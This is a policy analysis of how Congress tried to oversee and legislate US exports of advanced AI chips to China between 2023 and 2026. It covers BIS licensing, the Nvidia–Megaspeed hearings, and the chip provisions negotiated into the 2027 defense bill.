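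The report covers only applications whose recipient is in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and also on one of two BIS lists. One is the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license for American goods because BIS considers them a risk. The other names military end users. The Defense Department keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, so a license for Tencent or Alibaba would not belong in the report unless the company was also on a BIS list.

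BIS has some control over what it must disclose, because the report leaves out companies that are not on the Entity List, which BIS manages together with other agencies. Warren wrote in her July letter that BIS had added no one to the list since October 9, 2025, compared with 465 entries in 2023. She also cited a Reuters report that the agency had declined to list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks.

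Law firms largely agreed that the law's reach is modest. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) pointed out that committees could already request everything in the report. The law helps them because they no longer have to know what to ask for. DLA Piper's *President Trump signs the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency* (2025) advised exporters to prepare for questions from Congress about pending applications. Exporters also worried about leaks. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer exporters should weigh impact of new BIS licensing transparency law* (2025) warned that a lawsuit after a leak would come too late to protect a company's reputation.

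It is unclear whether Commerce delivered the first report on time or what it contained. ECRA also has an older requirement for a general report on export controls by December 31 each year, according to PolicyRisk's *§4824 Annual Report to Congress*. In July 2026 Warren was still asking BIS for the 2024 edition, which gives some reason to doubt that the newer report was on time.

Even a report delivered on time would come too late to affect most sales. If BIS approved a license in September 2026, the committees might first read about it in August 2027, when the chips could have been in use for months. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give the committees notice before BIS issued the license.

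### Investigations and the December hearings

The House select committee on China can investigate and publish findings, but it cannot send a bill to the floor. In April 2025 it reported on DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips and demanded information from Nvidia about its sales in Asia. Its investigations can help lawmakers who write bills, and committees can often get documents that companies would not give journalists. The select committee has to persuade BIS to act on its findings.

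Investigators drew much more attention in November 2026, after reports about Jensen Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang. The Senate Banking Committee asked Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify or face subpoenas (Pringle, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*). House investigators questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, two days before his public Senate hearing on December 3.

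At the Senate hearing, Huang said the chips were probably leaving Nvidia's supply chain after computer makers had built them into larger systems. He said it was hard to know who ultimately used them because those users were not his customers. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about only from recent news coverage. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

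The questions for Lutnick concern his department, Commerce. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) describes Axios reporting that some officials believed he was delaying action against Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that his department and others had agreed to put Megaspeed on a list of companies that raise security concerns, but that Commerce "has the pen." A classified memo about Huang's relationship had also reached Lutnick.

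Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said on December 3 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified the day before that the Commerce Department let him help shape export rules before it issued them. According to Kim, Teter had also shared drafts with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. Agencies often consult industry on technical rules, and Kim was summarizing Teter's testimony. But if Kim's account is right, Chinese buyers may have seen some rules before the public did.

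Lutnick had already postponed one appearance. On December 2, after repeated negotiations, threats of a subpoena and White House involvement, he agreed to testify publicly on December 17. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, did not want to rely on that promise. At his urging, the committee voted on December 3 to let its chairman, Tim Scott, issue a subpoena without another vote if Lutnick failed to appear. It was a voice vote, and nobody audibly objected.

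A subpoena would put pressure on Lutnick, but the Senate would have trouble enforcing it. If he defied it, the Senate could hold him in contempt and refer the case to a federal prosecutor, who works for the same administration. The law that lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas does not apply to an executive official who refuses by asserting a government privilege with the administration's authorization. Nvidia's directors, whom Scott and Warren said they might also subpoena, are private citizens without that protection. The vote mattered mainly because Republicans had joined Democrats, so Lutnick could no longer count on his own party to excuse him.

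### Nominees and outside audits

Senators can also bargain over appointments. In February 2021 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, placed a hold on Gina Raimondo, President Biden's nominee for commerce secretary, and demanded a commitment to keep Huawei on the Entity List. The Senate confirmed her a month later, 84 to 15, and Huawei stayed on the list. The administration had its own reasons to keep it there, so the hold may only have delayed her confirmation.

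A hold works by making the Senate spend floor time on a nominee. In September 2025 Senate Republicans changed the chamber's practice so it could confirm large groups of lower-level nominees in a single vote. Holds on officials such as the assistant secretaries at BIS therefore take up less of the majority's floor time. The change did not cover cabinet secretaries, but a hold cannot affect a secretary already in office.

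GAO audits are slower and less political. In December 2024, GAO published a review of how BIS had carried out the 2022 and 2023 chip rules and the trouble companies had complying with them. Such a review can show whether an agency has the staff and procedures to do its job. It would help less with a disputed license, because GAO can only recommend changes and the exporter may have shipped the chips before the auditors finish. Warren cited a June 2026 GAO report for her claim that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, so she asked BIS for its own number.

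### Whether BIS could carry out the new duties

BIS became slower in 2025 while handling fewer applications. Warren's letter takes these figures from the agency's annual reports:

| | Earlier period | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 38 days in 2023 | 62 days |
| Applications processed | about 38,000 a year on average, 2019–2023 | 30,500 |

The earlier average in the second row is calculated from Warren's statement that the 2025 figure was 20% lower. A falling caseload should have shortened the wait, so something other than volume caused the delay. Warren points to lost staff and to reports that Kessler was holding up applications so he could review the documents himself.

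Companies describe the same problem. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports a survey of American companies that trade with China. Only 30% of respondents thought BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for other export control agencies. The council's members want faster approvals, but their complaint is consistent with the official averages.

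The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has another explanation for the delays. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House that officials had been rubber-stamping licenses before the Trump administration. The bureau's *FY 2025 Annual Report* contrasts more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List under President Biden with 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025, though the two periods are of very different lengths. Careful reviews do take longer, but a stricter policy toward listed companies does not explain why companies doing routine business had to wait.

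The AI OVERWATCH Act would send the committees few applications to review. The records that Mast released contain 21 applications from about five months, which is roughly 50 a year, or one a week. BIS processed about 600 times as many applications in 2025. Each application under the Act would take far more work than an ordinary license, because BIS would have to investigate the buyer's past and certify the effect on American supply. The applications in the records averaged 42,000 chips each, which makes the extra work easier to justify. The 30-day notice would also lengthen the average wait from 62 days to 92.

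The workload under the Remote Access Security Act could be much larger. If BIS required licenses for 3,000 cloud rentals a year, its caseload would grow by about 10%, though a size threshold would reduce the number of rentals that need a license.

Location checks under the Chip Security Act would create work for investigators more than for licensing officers. Suppose the checks flagged 1,000 sites a year and each investigation took one officer two weeks. With 48 working weeks in a year, the agency would need this many additional officers:

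Officers needed = 1,000 × 2 ÷ 48 = about 42

Kessler asked Congress in July 2026 for money to hire many more officers than that. He called his enforcement unit "overburdened" and requested $215 million more, which would bring the agency's budget to $450 million and pay for more than 300 new enforcement officers, according to Legis1. That implies a current budget of about $235 million, which the request would nearly double, as Rep. Young Kim's office (2026) also says. If Congress approved the money, BIS could probably handle the location checks in this example. Without it, every new investigation would compete with existing smuggling cases.

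Congress can pay for staff and set deadlines, but it has no quick remedy if officials miss them. S. 4456, for example, would give BIS 90 days to write standards for trusted American companies. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, but a formal rescission was still on the agency's regulatory plan for 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update*. The agency can work quickly when its leaders want a rule, as it did with overseas data centers in November 2026.

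### What oversight changed

For most of 2026, oversight had little visible effect on H200 policy. The January hearing did not stop the rule, and the March letter apparently did not pause the licenses. Chinese import restrictions did more to keep chips out of China than congressional committees did.

Pressure from Congress seems to have worked better in November, when Republicans joined in and the allegations became embarrassing. Lutnick agreed to testify. Nvidia announced mandatory location software for many overseas cloud companies on November 30, the day before House members questioned Huang. BIS issued its rule on overseas data centers two days after the Senate committee threatened subpoenas. The timing suggests that Nvidia was responding partly to Congress. The evidence that BIS was doing so is weaker, because the agency had been studying Chinese rentals since August.

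The committees' largest achievement was putting the approval figures on the record. Critics of the H200 policy no longer had to rely on estimates of what BIS might allow, and defenders could point out that the agency had approved only a quarter of what companies wanted. The figures came too late for members to question individual sales before approval, which strengthens the case for advance notice more than the case for a complete ban.

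Congress's existing powers are therefore a poor substitute for a statute if the aim is to block a sale. They could still make a statute work better. BIS would write the certifications under the AI OVERWATCH Act and choose the methods under the Chip Security Act, and only committees that read the files and question officials would notice if BIS did this carelessly. At the December 17 hearing, senators can ask Lutnick how many of the 879,868 approved chips have shipped and to whom.

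## What happened to the bills from 2023 to 2026

None of the main chip bills had become law by early December 2026, although several had passed a committee or a chamber by large margins. The table lists the votes and their outcomes, including those on the annual defense bills (NDAAs) that carried chip measures.

| Date | Measure | Vote | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 8152) | Passed the House | Expired in January 2025 |
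| October 9, 2025 | Senate defense bill for fiscal 2026, with the GAIN AI Act | Senate, 77–20 | Negotiators removed the act |
| December 2025 | Final defense bill for fiscal 2026, without the act | House, 312–112; Senate, 77–20 | Became law |
| January 2026 | Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) | House, 369–22 | Waiting in the Senate; related language in the defense bill talks |
| January 2026 | AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–2 | A milder version in the defense bill talks |
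| March 2026 | Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–0 | A version in the defense bill talks |
| July 22, 2026 | House defense bill for fiscal 2027 (H.R. 8800) | House, 216–212 | Negotiators still settling a final text |

The votes on defense bills are poor evidence of support for chip controls. Senators approved the GAIN AI Act only as part of a huge military policy bill, and they passed the final version without it by the same margin. The close House vote in July 2026 also had other causes. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) describes the vote as largely along party lines. The bill included the SAVE America Act, a Republican measure on voter eligibility, according to *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

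The committee votes are better evidence, although members were voting on revised texts, which a Republican could support without openly opposing President Trump.

### Why large majorities were not enough

A bill with wide support can wait indefinitely in the Senate, because if one senator objects, the majority leader may have to spend days on procedure to pass it. He has little reason to do that for a bill that divides his party or annoys a president of the same party.

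The House passed two versions of the Remote Access Security Act. It passed the first less than four months before that Congress ended, and the bill expired, so its supporters had to reintroduce it. The second version passed with the support of 94% of the House members who voted and reached the Senate almost a year before the end of that Congress. It was still not law by June, when its sponsor was trying to attach it to the defense bill.

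Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, could also hold up a bill without criticizing it by not scheduling a vote. He first signaled support for the chip package on December 3, 2026.

Congress passed one standalone export control bill during this period. The law, which President Trump signed in August 2025, requires annual reports on some licenses but does not block any sales. Bills that would reduce companies' sales or take power from the president attract stronger opposition.

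A lopsided vote can also make members' support for a bill look stronger than it is. House members who expect a bill to stall in the Senate can vote for it with little political risk, because they will not have to defend its effects. The defense bill is a stricter test of support, since a provision that survives the negotiations will probably become law.

### How the GAIN AI Act fell out of the 2026 defense bill

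The GAIN AI Act's supporters in the fall of 2025 included Microsoft and Senator Roger Wicker, chairman of the Armed Services Committee. Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the White House opposed the bill.

After the Senate's approval in October, negotiators from the two chambers still had to agree on one text. Party leaders and the heads of the armed services committees negotiated in private and held no public votes on individual provisions, so no roll call shows who rejected the act. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans to drop it.

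The final bill restricted American investment in some Chinese technology companies. The negotiators' decision on the GAIN AI Act therefore seems to reflect objections to the act itself rather than a general wish to keep China policy out of the bill.

On December 8, 2025, the day after congressional leaders released the final text, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The act would have obstructed those sales, which gave the White House a particular reason to object.

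BIS included weaker protections for American buyers in its January 2026 rule, which it can repeal without Congress. Supporters of controls in Congress shifted from protecting American buyers' supply to restricting chip exports directly. Senator Jim Banks, who had led the GAIN AI Act, then sponsored the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act.

### How three chip bills reached the 2027 defense bill

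News outlets reported on July 14, 2026, that the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act would be included in the Senate's defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan to chip factories in adversary countries. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt similar controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines.

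The three bills were part of a manager's amendment, a large package of changes that a bill's leaders agree to add together. Wicker accepted Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act for the package. But Roll Call reported in September that the Senate would not take up the defense bill before the November elections, so the agreement to include the chip bills had no immediate effect.

The delay gave opponents more time. On September 3, industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out. They wrote that "merely creating the impression" of greater government control over American technology was harmful because foreign buyers might stop trusting the technology. The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on ASML's behalf.

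The Chinese embassy had already condemned the plan in July. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, said the United States should stop politicizing trade and technology, Chow reports. The statement was unlikely to persuade senators who wanted to limit China's access to chips, and supporters of the bills could cite it as a sign that they would work.

Scott approved the package on December 3, shortly before he opened the Senate hearing with Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to it, according to Faisal. Banks had announced nearly five months earlier that his bill was in the Senate's version.

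The two attempts differed in how much they would interfere with the president's policy:

| | GAIN AI Act in 2025 | Chip package in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to Trump's policy | Could have blocked H200 sales he was about to allow | Would make his ban on Blackwell sales law for at least 18 months, but add limits he had not sought |
| White House position | Urged Republicans to drop it | Said in November that existing chip restrictions were sufficient |
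| Industry | Nvidia and its trade association opposed it; Microsoft supported it | Industry groups lobbied against it; Anthropic was an exception |
| Result | Removed before the final vote | Approved for inclusion, with no final text yet |

### Whether the White House or the Banking Committee mattered more

The Banking Committee's control explains where the bills stopped, but not why the two attempts to use the defense bill went differently, since Scott chaired the committee during both. The White House's position changed more. In 2025 the White House worked to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill. In 2026 its officials had helped draft parts of the House bills, and the main ban matched what Trump had already decided.

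The administration still did not ask for the 2026 package. In September, White House spokesperson Kush Desai told Roll Call that the administration had built "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history." On November 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the government had curtailed remote access, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

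Bessent had some grounds for the second point, since the administration had issued its rules on rented computing a few days earlier, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). But BIS can suspend those rules as easily as it issued them. Bessent's statement is best read as an argument that new laws are unnecessary, which is weaker than a threat to veto them.

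Provisions that go beyond White House policy are the most likely to bother the administration. For example, a 30-day congressional review would slow H200 licenses, which the administration wants to decide case by case. An 18-month ban on Blackwell chips would constrain Trump much less, because he would lose only the option to offer them to China during that time.

### Summits with China

Meetings between Trump and Xi Jinping could have delayed the bills, because Republicans might have wanted to avoid undercutting the president during talks, and the White House might have wanted to be able to offer chips as a concession. Trump announced the H200 policy about six weeks after he met Xi in October 2025, and Reuters linked the decision to that meeting.

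Senate Democrats used Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 to press for the opposite result. Chuck Schumer, the minority leader, accused Trump of being the first president to negotiate away American export controls. Warren argued that Congress should set chip policy by law instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and China that included technology executives.

The evidence that summits delayed the bills in 2026 is weak. The Senate had put off the whole defense bill until after the elections, so the chip measures would have waited even without Xi's visit. Talks with China did not stop the administration from tightening its rules on overseas data centers in mid-November, the same week as Trump's trip to Asia. Scott approved the bills less than two weeks after Bessent returned from that trip.

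Summits may have influenced the content of the legislation more than its schedule. An 18-month ban interferes with fewer future talks than a permanent one, so a president who likes to bargain over chips would find it easier to accept. No published account of the negotiations confirms that this was the reason for the limit.

### Lobbying and what it changed

Nvidia's lobbying probably mattered in 2025, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the White House's opposition, since Nvidia and the White House wanted the same result. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act, Faisal reports. The figure is Banks's own, and federal lobbying filings would not show what Nvidia spent against one bill, because companies report their spending each quarter as a total for all subjects.

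*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the new chip provisions. Their task was harder than Nvidia's had been in 2025, because the package's central ban was already White House policy and the Chip Security Act had passed its House committee with no votes against it.

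The industry has had more success in changing the bills than in stopping them. After feedback from the industry, the Chip Security Act was revised to allow inspections and owners' statements. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The version under negotiation in December would instead require them to get US permission. That change matters a lot to ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

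These concessions may have made it easier for the remaining lawmakers to agree. They also make the bills' effects depend more on the officials who carry them out. Under the bills' text, BIS could refuse most permissions to service machines in China or grant nearly all of them.

At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require overseas neoclouds to use its own location software. This weakened the industry's warning that foreign customers would distrust chips that can report where they are, because a private requirement should worry those customers too. The trade groups could answer that buyers object mainly to a government mandate, but Nvidia's software can also track processors for US government audits.

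### The online campaign of January 2026

In the week before the House committee voted on the AI OVERWATCH Act, conservative influencers attacked it on X in a burst of similar posts. They called it an attempt by Trump's opponents to take away his authority. Sacks endorsed one of the posts, which linked the attacks to the White House. Some supporters of the bill suspected coordination because the posts were worded similarly, but that alone is not enough to establish who organized them or whether anyone paid for them.

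The posts were aimed at Republicans, who would worry more than Democrats about seeming disloyal to Trump. They did not work in committee, where only two members voted against the bill. Mast's new text had given Republicans a good answer to the charge of disloyalty, because it would write the president's own Blackwell policy into law.

After the committee vote, the campaign may have made House leaders hesitate to schedule a bill that the president's AI adviser had attacked in public. But the Chip Security Act, which the campaign did not target, also ended up in the defense bill talks, so the House's slow schedule is at least as likely an explanation.

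### What polls can explain

When Banks called for passage of the chip export-control bill at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California on December 5, he said more than 60% of Americans believed the country should not send its "highest-end chips to China," according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The Ronald Reagan Institute's survey for the forum, released two days earlier, included two relevant questions.

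| Question | More restrictive answer | Less restrictive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What should be the priority of US chip trade policy? | Preventing China from gaining a military advantage in advanced AI: 64% | Letting American companies sell their technology abroad: 24% |
| Should the government strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China? | Support: 57% | Oppose: 36% |

Banks's figure fits the first question, which did not ask about a ban on sales. The second question is closer to what the bills would do, and support was seven points lower. The first question's wording probably favored restrictions, because one answer mentioned a military threat while the other mentioned only company sales, not the jobs or research that supporters of exports usually cite.

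A 57% majority is still substantial, and it makes voting for the package safer for most members. But the poll cannot explain that week's events, because the institute published it the same day Scott gave his approval. Polls also rarely measure whether voters would choose a candidate because of an issue as specialized as chip licensing. A company with billions of dollars at stake has a stronger reason than most voters to follow every change in the text.

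### What the Nvidia controversy changed

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and returned to the job 11 days later, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He told senators that he did not believe she was a Chinese asset and that the government had not warned him about her, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

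The public reports do not prove that the relationship led to smuggling. How chips leave Nvidia's control matters more for the bills.

The bills already had bipartisan support before the controversy. The House committee had approved the Chip Security Act unanimously eight months before Huang resigned, and all three bills were in the Senate package by July. But they became more urgent in November. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported on November 24 that many Republicans were signaling support for tighter controls, possibly enough to override a veto.

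Scott's explanation at the hearing supports the view that the controversy helped. In his opening statement, which Hendrix transcribed, he cited reports of diverted chips and of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Chip Security Act deals with diversion, and Senator Dave McCormick's language deals with remote access. Scott also ordered Nvidia to preserve its records on alleged diversions (Williams and Cirrone, 2026, *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation*).

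The calendar may instead explain Scott's timing. Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December, so he would have had to take a position around then whatever happened at Nvidia. The controversy more plausibly influenced which position he took. In 2025, a Republican who sided with Nvidia could say he was protecting a leading American company, but that argument became harder to make while his own committee was investigating the company's sales.

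Trump's public support for Huang did not stop the bills from advancing. Trump called Huang twice while Huang was out of the job, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return, according to Mollman and Feldman. On the day of the hearing, Trump wrote that the federal investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise," and that Huang should be free to continue if it found nothing important. The post did not make clear Trump's position on the chip package.

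Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, suggested to Marketplace that the two subjects were connected. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chips. His prediction is consistent with the sequence of events, but neither side has described such an agreement.

The elections also changed what opponents could gain by waiting. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Banking Committee, told Politico that "Chairman Elizabeth Warren" and a number of the committee's Republicans would keep up the pressure even if Trump's opposition weakened interest elsewhere in the party. Warren was still the senior Democrat, so he was looking ahead to the next Congress. She cosponsors S. 4456, whose ban has no end date. Opponents might prefer the 18-month version in December to a negotiation with her in January.

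### What could still change

Negotiators had not released the final defense bill by December 4, but Faisal cites Bloomberg reporting that suggested they might do so within days. On December 5, Banks still spoke of the Senate's action as yet to come, and said that his bill and those of McCormick, Cotton and Senator Pete Ricketts were "baked into that bill as well." Neither chamber had voted on a final version with the chip measures.

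According to Faisal, the package combined the Blackwell ban, the 30-day review of other licenses, location checks, the limits on chipmaking machines, and language on Chinese companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centers. Several disputes depend on the exact wording, such as whether the review has fast-track rules. The language on overseas data centers could create a power to require licenses or something stricter.

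A veto looks unlikely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump wants the defense bill's higher spending and money for the war with Iran, so he will have to sign it almost regardless of what else it contains. Steinhauser, whose group campaigns on AI safety, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. That is a personal judgment, but it means even a supporter sees a considerable chance of failure.

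West's reasoning is sound, though Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Support for the chip measures would not guarantee another override, because members would be voting on the whole bill. The 216 votes for the House version in July were 70 short of two-thirds of those voting. A final text without the most partisan provisions would probably get much more support, judging by the 312 votes in December 2025.

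The date Congress finishes work on the bill could also matter. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or return a bill, and this Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. If he received the bill on Monday, December 21, he could wait until Friday, January 1 to veto it, leaving both chambers one full day and a morning to override him. If he received it on December 23 or later, the ten days would run past the end of the Congress, and he could kill the bill by not signing it.

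Any chip bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, as the first Remote Access Security Act did two years earlier, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
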